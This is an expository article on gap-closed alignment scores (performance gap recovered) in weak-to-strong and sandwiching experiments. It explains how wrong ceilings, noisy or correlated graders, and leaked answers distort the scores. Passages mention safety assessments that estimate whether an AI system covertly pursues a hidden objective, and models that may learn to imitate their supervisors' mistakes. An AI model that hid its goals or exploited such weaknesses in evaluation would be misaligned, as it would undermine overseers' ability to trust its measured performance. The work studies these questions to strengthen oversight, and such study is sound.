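# Gap-closed alignment scores when the correct answers are unavailable

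## What a gap-closed score measures and where it needs the truth

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. Most current methods rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people preferred. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones, but becomes doubtful once a model produces, say, a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. The supervision problem is that people must train and judge systems whose answers they cannot check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that human approval of such work does not indicate correctness, and that training for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers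 miss.

Researchers who propose a remedy need some way to tell whether it works, and a common yardstick is the gap-closed score. It locates a method's result between two reference points. The floor is the performance of the weak supervisor or the untreated model, and it scores 0. The ceiling is the performance that would count as closing the whole gap, and it scores 1. For any performance measure,

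$$\text{gap-closed score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a small model answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no test questions correctly. A larger model reaches 72% when trained only on the small model's answers, and 80% when trained on the correct answers instead. The gap-closed score is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6, because training on the small model's answers closed 12 points of the 20-point gap.

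The best-known version of the score uses three such models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how humans might supervise superhuman models by putting a weak model in the human's place. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small pretrained model on correct answers to make the weak supervisor. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on labels the supervisor generated. To obtain the ceiling, they fine-tuned the large model on correct answers instead. They named the resulting fraction performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same steps and formula, and researchers at Anthropic still use PGR to grade alignment research by AI agents.

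The score falls below 0 when the student does worse than its supervisor and rises above 1 when the student beats the ceiling. It is undefined when the floor and ceiling are equal. The research group EleutherAI came close to this case with open models. Every model performed almost perfectly on four of its 25 datasets, which left no gap worth measuring, so the team set those datasets aside. The score also depends on how performance is measured. Linear changes of scale don't affect it, so counting errors instead of correct answers still gives 0.6 in the example. Non-linear changes do, and converting the same three accuracies to log-odds gives 0.55.

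A strong student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0, although it had done exactly what its training rewarded. The score rises only if the student disagrees with the supervisor and is right more often than wrong when it does. In the running example, the student might correct the supervisor on 20% of the questions and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 8%, which raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. If those two figures were swapped, the student would still disagree on 28% of the questions, but its accuracy would be 48%. Anyone with both sets of answers can count the disagreements, but they also need the correct answers to tell these two students apart.

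### Four places where correct answers enter

A PGR experiment uses ground truth (the correct answers) to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, to score all three systems on test data, and sometimes to choose settings or a stopping point. On a superhuman task whose answers nobody can check, researchers can still have a weak supervisor, but they can't use correct answers for any of the other steps.

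When people cannot reliably judge the answers, they are themselves the weak supervisor, so nobody has to create one. Burns and colleagues created theirs by splitting each language dataset in half, training a small model on correct answers for one half and having it label the other. This is only an analogy for human supervision, since a small model's mistakes need not resemble human ones, and supervisors with equal accuracy but different patterns of error produced very different student models.

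Training the ceiling model requires many correct answers. In the chess experiments, each training set held 50,000 puzzles, and a ceiling model has to be trained on the best move for every one. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that for superhuman tasks that humans can't evaluate, "we will not have access to ground truth labels". They use the labels today for scientific and evaluation purposes.

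The loss of test scoring is more damaging and easier to overlook. Without correct answers on the test set, researchers can't measure the 60%, the 72% or the 80%. Even someone who learned the ceiling from another source couldn't compute the score or tell whether the method had helped. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training on an easier task in the hope that performance carries over to a harder one. They note that researchers cannot measure the carry-over directly if they cannot evaluate performance on the harder task. But test sets are small. The chess test set held 5,000 puzzles, a tenth of a training set, so a modest supply of trusted answers might be enough to score the test but not to train a ceiling.

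Correct answers can also influence the score less visibly, through the choice of settings and stopping point. A student that trains for too long on weak labels starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes, so stopping early helps, and the best moment to stop is easy to find by tracking accuracy on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues call using the correct answers this way cheating. On language tasks, it raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the model at the end of training, and by about 10 over a student stopped according to its agreement with the weak labels. In the running example, ten points would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.7. The student chosen this way really is better, but nobody could have identified it in the target setting, where the correct answers are unavailable.

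The methods reported in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" do not use correct answers to decide when to stop training. The researchers did, however, evaluate students against the correct answers many times while developing those methods. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks during development. One method also depends indirectly on the correct answers. It pushes the student to be confident in its own predictions, using a threshold that puts half of each batch on either side. Half is the right proportion because the researchers had already balanced the correct answers. They note that for unbalanced data the proportion should come from the weak model's predictions. EleutherAI also decides when to stop training without correct answers, using a validation set of weak predictions instead. Researchers could still use such procedures on a superhuman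 task, or tune on other tasks that have answer keys, but they would have no assurance that the settings suit the new task.

Ground-truth labels can also be unreliable. One of the three task families in Burns and colleagues is reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. The answer counted as correct is the one a human labeller preferred, so a student with better judgement than the labellers would be marked wrong when that judgement led it to disagree with them.

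### Three meanings of "ceiling"

The 80% ceiling in the running example is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. Burns and colleagues write that this intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows". The ceiling can also be defined as expert accuracy or a perfect score, which changes the gap-closed score even though the method's accuracy is still 72%. The method scores 0.6 against the trained ceiling. If experts answer 90% of the example's questions correctly, it scores 12/30 = 0.4 against the experts, and it scores 12/40 = 0.3 against a perfect score.

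The trained ceiling is the natural choice for measuring how much performance is lost to poor supervision, because the student and the ceiling model can share everything except their labels. But the ceiling depends on the training procedure as well as the model. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 82% by fine-tuning models on correct answers, and 72% by training only a linear classifier on the models' frozen internal activations. The choice of procedure alone therefore changed the ceiling by ten points. They accounted for this in their reward-modelling experiments, where they gave both the student and the ceiling model an extra round of training on unlabelled text, since it improved both.

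The domain that the correct labels come from also matters. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on a different domain from the one that supplied their training data. Students trained with a method called ANCHOR score on average 5.45 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test domain, but only 0.23 points below one trained on correct labels from the students' own training domain. Nearly all of the 5.45-point shortfall therefore comes from the change of domain, though a researcher who used only the test-domain model as the ceiling could easily blame weak supervision. When the test stays within the training domain, the same students exceed their ceiling by only 0.11 points on average, but this means a trained ceiling is evidently a reference point and not an upper limit.

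Expert performance needs no training run, so it is attractive where experts exist. But a capable model can surpass the experts, and its better answers may look like mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. On closer examination, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The agent's answers matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Without that second look, the experts would have scored perfectly against their own answer key, and the agent's better answers would have been marked wrong.

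Some other gap fractions use a perfect score as their ceiling, which has the advantage that nobody has to measure it. However, the resulting number combines the shortfall from imperfect supervision with the shortfall that remains even with correct labels. In the running example, the strong model missed the 20 points between 80% and 100% even with correct labels, so a method that improved only the supervision could not be expected to recover them.

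Any error in the answer key also becomes an error in the gap-closed score. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. They repaired 29 of the 50 condensed matter theory problems in CMT-Benchmark and discarded one, and the mean accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure. A physicist who made no mistakes would probably have scored well below 100% on the original version. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this was because the corrected set is shorter. It keeps 116 of the original 202 questions, and the model went from about 96 correct answers to about 91. The auditors had concentrated on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. Removing broken questions is reasonable, but looking for them only among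 a model's failures biases the result in that model's favour.

### Beyond human ability and beyond checking

People can sometimes check the answer to a task that no human has managed to do. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches space near each point) is a non-zero constant. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the map and the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the map sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse.

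Checking the map takes only a brief calculation. Finding it was harder, because about 1,299 coefficients of the determinant must all vanish, while a generic polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the example with the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day the example was announced.

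For tasks like this one, test scores can still be computed, since anyone can mark an answer right or wrong. The trained ceiling is harder to obtain because a ceiling model needs thousands of correct answers to train on, and a checker can confirm a correct answer but cannot supply one.

People already attempt other tasks whose results nobody can mark. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree about what is correct on crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, which most people can do. The difficult ones are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their central example is the overall safety assessment, which uses a body of experiments to estimate how likely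 it is that a new AI system is covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can already make such estimates, but they cannot safely deploy the system in a high-stakes situation to check them. Expert consensus is a poor substitute for an answer key. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, so a sceptic's answer would have been marked wrong under an answer key from that period.

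Whether an answer can be checked also depends on who is checking. Sandwiching experiments score non-expert supervisors against expert answers, but in the target setting there is no better-informed party to provide those answers. EleutherAI points out that in weak-to-strong training, even if a model happens to generalise as intended, verifying this takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. A gap-closed score can therefore still be computed for difficult questions if someone can check the answers, but otherwise both the ceiling and the test scores are unavailable.

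Researchers can try to replace the missing ceiling with a measurable stand-in, such as expert performance or the performance of a model trained on imperfect labels, but it is unclear what conclusions the resulting score would support. A harder question is whether any gap score can be computed in the target setting, since measuring the floor and the method's own result also requires correct answers.

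## How a wrong or missing ceiling changes the score

Suppose that researchers can mark the test answers correctly but have to guess the ceiling. The guess, or stand-in ceiling, affects only the denominator of the gap-closed score, so its effect follows from the definition by algebra:

$$\text{reported score} = \text{true score} \times \frac{\text{true ceiling} - \text{floor}}{\text{stand-in} - \text{floor}}$$

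In the running example, the floor is 60%, the method reaches 72% and the true ceiling is 80%, so the true score is 0.6. With the same student answers, a stand-in ceiling of 76% shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16 and raises the reported score to 0.6 × 20/16 = 0.75. A stand-in of 90% widens the gap to 30 points and lowers the score to 0.40.

Guessing the ceiling too low distorts the score more than guessing too high by the same amount. A stand-in four points below the true ceiling adds 0.15 to the score, while one four points above it (84%) subtracts 0.10. The size of the gap matters more. If the true ceiling were 64% and the method reached 62.4%, the true score would still be 0.6, but a stand-in two points too low would double it to 1.2.

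Real experiments have gaps this small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a pairing in which Mistral-7B supervises Llama3-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the supervisor's accuracy was 11.6% and the trained ceiling was 12.6%, so a one-point error in the ceiling could double the gap or eliminate it. On two other benchmarks the supervisor was more accurate than the ceiling model (89.4% against 86.5% on one of them), and the paper treats PGR as invalid there. A carelessly chosen stand-in can also fall below the supervisor's accuracy when the true ceiling does not. With a stand-in of 58%, the running example's 12-point improvement would score −6.

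If the stand-in is above the floor, the score still has the right sign, because it is positive exactly when the method beats the floor. A range for the ceiling also gives a range for the score. Researchers who can defend a ceiling between 76% and 90% can report a score between 0.40 and 0.75. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the score against a perfect ceiling, 0.3 in the running example, is always available as a lower bound. An upper bound requires evidence that the ceiling is at least a certain height, which is harder to get.

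### Which comparisons survive a wrong ceiling

Often the question is which of two methods is better, and a wrong ceiling may not affect the answer. If a second method reaches 75% on the same task, the two methods score 0.60 and 0.75 against the true ceiling, and 0.40 and 0.50 against a stand-in of 90%. The order and ratio of the scores stay the same because both gains are divided by the same positive number.

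Researchers have long scored agents that play Atari video games, for example, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Some use a professional gamer as the human ceiling, and others use the world record. In the game Breakout, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), random play earns 2 points, the gamer 30 and the record holder 864. The agent MuZero earns 799 and the agent Dreamer 384. With the gamer as ceiling, MuZero scores about 28 and Dreamer more than 13. With the record as ceiling, they score 0.92 and 0.44. MuZero is about twice as far above random play as Dreamer on both scales, but only the gamer's scale makes both agents look vastly superhuman. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls such claims of superhuman play misleading because the median world record is about 44 on the gamer's scale.

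The ranking of methods is reliable only if they share a ceiling. Suppose the second method includes extra training that also helps the ceiling model, so that the student reaches 74% and its ceiling rises to 84%. The method then scores 14/24 = 0.58 and ranks below the first method's 0.60, even though its student is more accurate. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues gave both models extra training, which raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20% even against the higher ceiling.

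Averages across tasks are less safe. In the invented example below, the first task has a floor of 60%, and method A reaches 72% while method B reaches 66%. The second task has a floor of 50%, and A reaches 53% while B reaches 58%.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| First task, true ceiling of 80% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| First task, stand-in of 90% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second task, true ceiling of 70% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
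| Average with both true ceilings | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| Average with the stand-in on the first task | 0.275 | 0.30 |

A has the higher average score with the true ceilings, but B has the higher average with the stand-in, even though the ranking within each task stays the same. The stand-in raises the first task's ceiling, which reduces that task's weight in the average, and the first task is where A did better.

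In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) averaged the scores of several agents over 55 games, and the ranking of two agents, Rainbow and IQN, depends on the ceiling. With a human gamer's scores as ceilings, Rainbow averages 9.12 and IQN 8.85. With world records as ceilings, IQN leads by 0.21 to 0.17. The gamer had played a few games badly, among them Crazy Climber and Video Pinball, and the tiny denominators let those games dominate the average. Hafner and colleagues recommend using world records and capping each game's score at 1. The cap stops a few games from dominating the average, but it also hides any progress beyond the record.

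Measuring the shortfall in points avoids this problem because it involves no division. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, replacing the ceiling trained on the test domain with the one trained on the students' own domain lowers the average shortfall by the same 5.22 points for ANCHOR and three other methods of training a student on weak labels, so their ranking can't change.

A wrong ceiling can also reverse the ranking of two pairs of models, even when both are scored on the same task with the same ceiling. Suppose a second pair has a better supervisor, at 70%, and a student that reaches 75%. With the true ceiling of 80%, this pair scores 5/10 = 0.50, below the first pair's 0.60. With a stand-in of 76%, it scores 5/6 = 0.83, above the first pair's 0.75. The stand-in is four points too low, which shrinks the second pair's supervisor-to-ceiling gap by 40% but the first pair's by only 20%.

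A wrong ceiling can hide whether weak supervision gets better or worse as models grow. Larger students usually have higher ceilings. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that for a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, because the students' accuracy levelled off while the ceiling kept rising. With one fixed stand-in ceiling for every student, the score would have been flat where accuracy was flat, hiding the growing amount of ability that the weak labels failed to bring out.

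### When the answer key contains mistakes

So far the test answers have been correct. Now let a fallible grader supply them, and suppose that on a yes-or-no task the grader is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, independently of which questions the models get wrong. A model with true accuracy *a* earns a mark when it and the grader are both right, or both wrong, since on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer. Its measured accuracy is therefore

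$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With *e* = 0.1, the running example's accuracies of 60%, 72% and 80% become 58%, 67.6% and 74%. The gap-closed score is still 9.6/16 = 0.6, because subtracting the floor removes the added *e* and the division cancels the factor (1 − 2*e*). The plain gain keeps that factor, so it shrinks from 12 points to 9.6.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove the corresponding straight-line relation for any number of answer options, provided the grader's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. They also trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits after corrupting 36% of the labels. Throughout training, its accuracy on the corrupted labels and on the correct ones followed the predicted line almost exactly.

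The grader need not even be equally reliable on right and wrong answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general relation for a judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers. If the judge accepts a share *q*₁ of right answers and rejects a share *q*₀ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,a + (1 - q_0)$$

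Measured accuracy is again a straight-line function of true accuracy. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones would turn true accuracies of 60%, 72% and 80% into measured accuracies of 65%, 74% and 80%, and the score would still be 9/15 = 0.6. Someone who knows the two rates can also calculate the true accuracies from the measured ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, but a gap-closed score doesn't need it if the same two rates hold for all three models.

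Even when errors in the key leave the fraction unchanged, they shrink the gap, so chance variation affects the score more. With *e* = 0.4, the 20-point gap shrinks to 4 points, and a one-point error in the method's measured accuracy changes the score by 0.25 instead of 0.05. At *e* = 0.5, grading is no better than chance, so all three models have a measured accuracy of 50% and the score is undefined.

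The protection also fails if the ceiling is fixed at 100%. The method has truly closed 12/40 = 0.3 of the distance to a perfect score. With *e* = 0.1, the measured figure is 9.6/42 = 0.23, because the grader's mistakes change the measured scores of the floor and the method but not the ceiling. A flawless model would score only 90% on this key. Replacing 100% with 90% restores the 0.3, but this requires knowing *e*.

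### When the grader shares a model's mistakes

The weak point of the independent-error result is the assumption in its name. Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, and a grader and a model that learned from similar data may well go wrong together. To see what this does, let *s* be the share of questions that the grader and the model both get wrong. They are both right on a share *a* − *e* + *s*, so the measured accuracy is

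$$a - e + 2s$$

If the errors are independent, *s* equals *e*(1 − *a*) and the earlier formula applies. Otherwise, *s* can range from zero to *e* in the running example and can differ between models. The table holds the grader's accuracy at 90% and varies only which questions the student gets wrong.

| Student's errors, with a 90% accurate grader | Floor | Student | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
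| Independent of the grader's | 58% | 67.6% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Include all of the grader's | 58% | 82% | 74% | 1.50 |
| Include none of the grader's | 58% | 62% | 74% | 0.25 |

The student is right on 72% of the questions in every row. A grader who is right 90% of the time can therefore make the same gain look like a quarter of the gap or one and a half times the gap, and the three measured accuracies are not enough to tell which row applies.

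Medical researchers have long faced this problem because they often have to assess a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* works through a case in which the older test finds only half of the infected patients and the new test actually finds 80%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test appears to find 80%. If their results are moderately correlated among the infected (a correlation of 0.4), it appears to find 96%, because the patients it misses are mostly patients the older test missed too. Comparisons between two new tests can be less biased. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one of them shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

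Statistical corrections help only a little here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several standard corrections on simulated data, and all performed poorly when the errors were correlated, a case none was designed for. Imperfect references are common, and their errors can be large. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement among expert labellers of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing. In Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss could score fairly high on a widely recommended accuracy measure.

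A judge model can also be more reliable on one model's answers than on another's, with similar results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judge models to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that have an answer key. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both judges were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma, so the straight line relating true accuracy to judged accuracy was different for each model. Correcting the results as if one line applied to both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A PGR experiment compares models of two sizes trained on two kinds of label, and a judge probably won't be equally reliable on all of them.

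Toner and Storkey prove a general version of this warning. The model that scores best on a faulty key is guaranteed to be the best, whatever the models and the data, only when the mistakes are independent, evenly spread, and few enough that the correct answer stays the most common label. In one of their examples, 42% of the labels were wrong in a lopsided way, and choosing the size of a decision tree (a simple branching classifier) by its accuracy on those labels lowered its true accuracy by 18%. Faulty labels can still be useful without this guarantee. When Toner and Storkey used them to decide when to stop training neural networks, the result matched or overlapped with stopping on correct labels in 93% of their settings, including many with uneven mistakes. The mistakes were artificial, though, rather than produced by another model.

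### When the weak supervisor is the grader

Shared error is most extreme when the weak supervisor is the only available grader. This is the natural situation in the target setting, where the supervisor's judgement is the best that people have. The supervisor agrees with itself on every question, so the measured floor is 100%. In the running example, the student disagrees with the supervisor on 28% of the questions. The supervisor marks all of these answers wrong, including the student's correct ones, which make up 20% of all questions. A 12-point improvement therefore appears as a 28-point loss.

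The student's measured accuracy of 72% equals its true accuracy only by coincidence. A second student, with the numbers of corrections and spoiled answers swapped, would have a true accuracy of 48% but the same measured accuracy. Adding a ceiling to the formula does not help. If a model trained on correct answers disagreed with the supervisor on 30% of the questions, its measured accuracy would be 70%, and both students would score (72 − 100)/(70 − 100) = 0.93. Because every difference from the supervisor counts as an error, the score depends on how often a student disagrees with the supervisor, not on whether those disagreements make it more or less accurate.

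To such a grader, the confidence method of Burns and colleagues would have seemed to make the student worse. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, while substantially reducing the student's agreement with the supervisor, mostly on questions where the supervisor was wrong.

### What disagreement alone can establish

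If there is no trustworthy grader at all, researchers can still put the student's answers beside the supervisor's and count the differences. On a yes-or-no task exactly one of the two is right wherever they disagree. Let *d* be the share of questions on which they disagree, and *p* the share of those on which the student is right. Questions on which they agree add equally to both accuracies and drop out of the difference, so

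$$\text{gain} = dp - d(1-p) = d(2p-1)$$

In the running example, *d* is 0.28 and *p* is 20/28, or about 0.71, so the gain is again 12 points. If a question has more than two possible answers, the student and supervisor can both be wrong even when they disagree. The gain is then *d* times the difference between the student's share of right answers and the supervisor's on the questions where they disagree.

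Researchers can observe *d*, but *p* depends on the correct answers. The gain rises from −*d* to *d* as *p* rises from 0 to 1, so a disagreement rate of 28% could mean anything from a 28-point loss to a 28-point gain. Even if researchers knew that the true distance between floor and ceiling was 20 points, the gap-closed score could lie anywhere between −1.4 and 1.4. But only the disputed questions affect the gain, so trusted answers to a sample of them would be enough to estimate it.

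In two imaginary cases, the questions are the same, and the supervisor and student give the same answers with the same stated confidence. Only the answer key differs. The first case uses the key from the running example, so the supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and the student on 72%. The second case reverses the key on every question on which the supervisor and student disagree, so the supervisor is right on 72% and the student on 60%. The gain is +12 points in the first case and −12 in the second. Any procedure that uses only the questions and the models must return the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

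Knowing the supervisor's true accuracy usually doesn't settle whether the student is better than the supervisor. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student disagrees with it on 28% of the questions, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 88%, depending on the answer key. But the student is certainly worse if its disagreement rate is more than twice the supervisor's error rate. For example, a supervisor that is right 95% of the time leaves only 5% of the questions to correct, so a student that disagrees on 28% must get wrong at least 23% that the supervisor got right, and its accuracy is at least 18 points lower.

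Disagreement also rules out some claims about the two models together. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, while complete agreement excludes nothing. In the running example, at least one model is wrong on each of the disputed 28%, so their average accuracy is at most 86%. A single model's answers constrain its accuracy even less. For a ten-question test with two labels, Corrada-Emmanuel counts 286 combinations of how often each label appears in the answer key and how many of each the model gets right. If the model chose one label four times and the other six times, 35 combinations remain, and they include every score from zero to ten.

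Burns and colleagues list estimating errors without labels among their open questions. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what an answer could look like. They consider someone who has a complete description of one labelled domain and unlimited unlabelled questions from another. A researcher who has answer keys for easy tasks and wants to know how a model does on hard ones is in a similar position. They prove that, without further assumptions, this person can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new domain only if the available information already fixes how the correct labels there depend on the questions.

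The proof uses a pair of worlds much like the two above. Suppose that two different labellings of the new domain both fit everything known. Choose a classifier that, on every question where the labellings differ, gives an answer that is less likely under the first than under the second. This classifier makes more errors in the first world than in the second, although the available data are identical. Determining an arbitrary model's accuracy is therefore as hard as determining the right answers. Garg and colleagues still propose a method that often predicts accuracy well, but they argue that any such method relies on an assumption about how the new domain differs from the old and will fail when that assumption is wrong.

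In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) estimate the accuracies of several classifiers from their predictions alone by assuming that the classifiers err independently. Under that assumption, the pattern of agreement helps show which classifiers are reliable and rules out many of the rival answer keys. The assumption is unlikely to hold for a student trained on its supervisor's labels. If the two models in the running example erred independently, they would agree on about 54% of the questions, but they agree on 72%.

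Researchers could drop the ceiling and report the plain gain of 12 points. Readers could then tell whether the method helped and how it compared with others on the same task, but not how much of the possible improvement remained. A more practical alternative to a ceiling is a strong model trained on whatever correct labels are available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides that model's error by the error of the student trained on weak labels, counting only avoidable error in both cases. A ratio below 1 means that the weak labels were not worth using. If the strong model reached 70% accuracy with a small labelled set and a perfect score were possible, the ratio in the running example would be 30/28, or about 1.07, a slight advantage for weak supervision. Neither the gain nor the ratio requires a ceiling model, but both require marking the student's answers against a correct key.

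## Experiments that hide known answers from the supervisor

Researchers can study tasks whose answers they already know and withhold those answers from the supervisor, who trains or questions the model without them. This puts the supervisor in roughly the position people would be in on a superhuman task. The researchers use the answers only to score the result. Because they have the answers, they can measure the floor, the method and the ceiling, and calculate a gap-closed score as usual.

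Weak-to-strong experiments use a small model as the supervisor, and sandwiching experiments use non-experts. Both give scores for tasks where nobody needs the method, since anyone who has the answers could train on them directly. It is much less clear what those scores imply for tasks where people would need the method.

### Weak models in place of people

Later work still copies the design of the experiments that Burns and colleagues ran three years ago. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so the gap between supervisor and student could be small or very large. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models.

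On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap after plain training on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When the supervisor and student were furthest apart, the median share of the gap closed was about 25% with plain training and nearly 80% with the confidence method. On chess, plain training closed almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could close more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. In reward modelling, it usually closed about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

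No remedy worked in every setting. The confidence method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. Training a chain of models, each on labels from the next smaller one, helped with chess but made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The reward-modelling result is the closest of the three to everyday alignment work and the hardest to interpret. A ceiling model trained on labellers' preferences learns any biases they share, so the 10% measures how well weak labels teach a student to predict people's choices. A superhuman reward model would need to recognise the better reply, and a score for that could be quite different.

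Replications confirm that students usually beat their supervisors, but they provide weaker evidence for the confidence method. EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence method beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but the average benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the method in this range of model sizes.

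*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports results for three of the original language datasets, with Qwen-14B as the student. SciQ tests science knowledge, BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and CosmosQA tests common-sense reasoning about a text.

| Supervisor and training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain training | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, confidence method | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
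| Qwen-1.8B, plain training | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence method | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

With GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence method lowered the student's accuracy on BoolQ from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's own 64.9%. With the same two models, the method raised accuracy on SciQ by more than four points. Someone with a new task and no answer key would have to guess which of the two datasets the task resembled.

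### When the hidden answers leak into the method

The correct answers can still influence the student when they are withheld from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, accuracy often peaked before the student had gone through the training data once. Using the correct answers to stop training at the peak added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck.

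The confidence method made the correct answers less valuable for deciding when to stop training. For wide gaps on the language tasks, stopping by the correct answers instead of the weak labels added about 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence method. This smaller difference is an advantage in the target setting, where nobody could locate the true peak, but the finished student's ordinary PGR doesn't show it separately.

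A headline figure can also depend partly on a method that people could not use without the correct answers. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues combined the extra training on unlabelled text with stopping at the true peak, and only the second step requires the correct answers. Together they brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, which is competitive with the other task families.

The ceiling model received that training too. Suppose that in the running example it raised both the student and the ceiling by four points, to 76% and 84%. The score would be 16/20 = 0.80 with the old ceiling and 16/24 = 0.67 with the new one. Using the old ceiling would mean attributing to the weak labels an improvement that came from the text.

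Researchers in the target setting would still have correct answers from other tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses these to train the strong model to recognise which questions it can answer. The model then learns from its own answers to those questions and from the weak labels on the rest. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this scored 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35 on the three datasets, better than either method in the table. The approach assumes that the model's ability to recognise which questions it can answer carries over from tasks with answer keys to tasks without them.

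### Two differences that flatter the score

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments differ from supervising superhuman models, and both probably make today's scores too high.

Future models may copy their supervisors more easily than the students in these experiments did. A model trained on vast amounts of human text will be good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. If people then train it on their own labels, it may learn to answer as a person would, and its gap-closed score would be 0. The models in the experiments had no comparable training in imitating smaller models. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. With human supervisors that trend could reverse, since a more capable model would probably also imitate people better.

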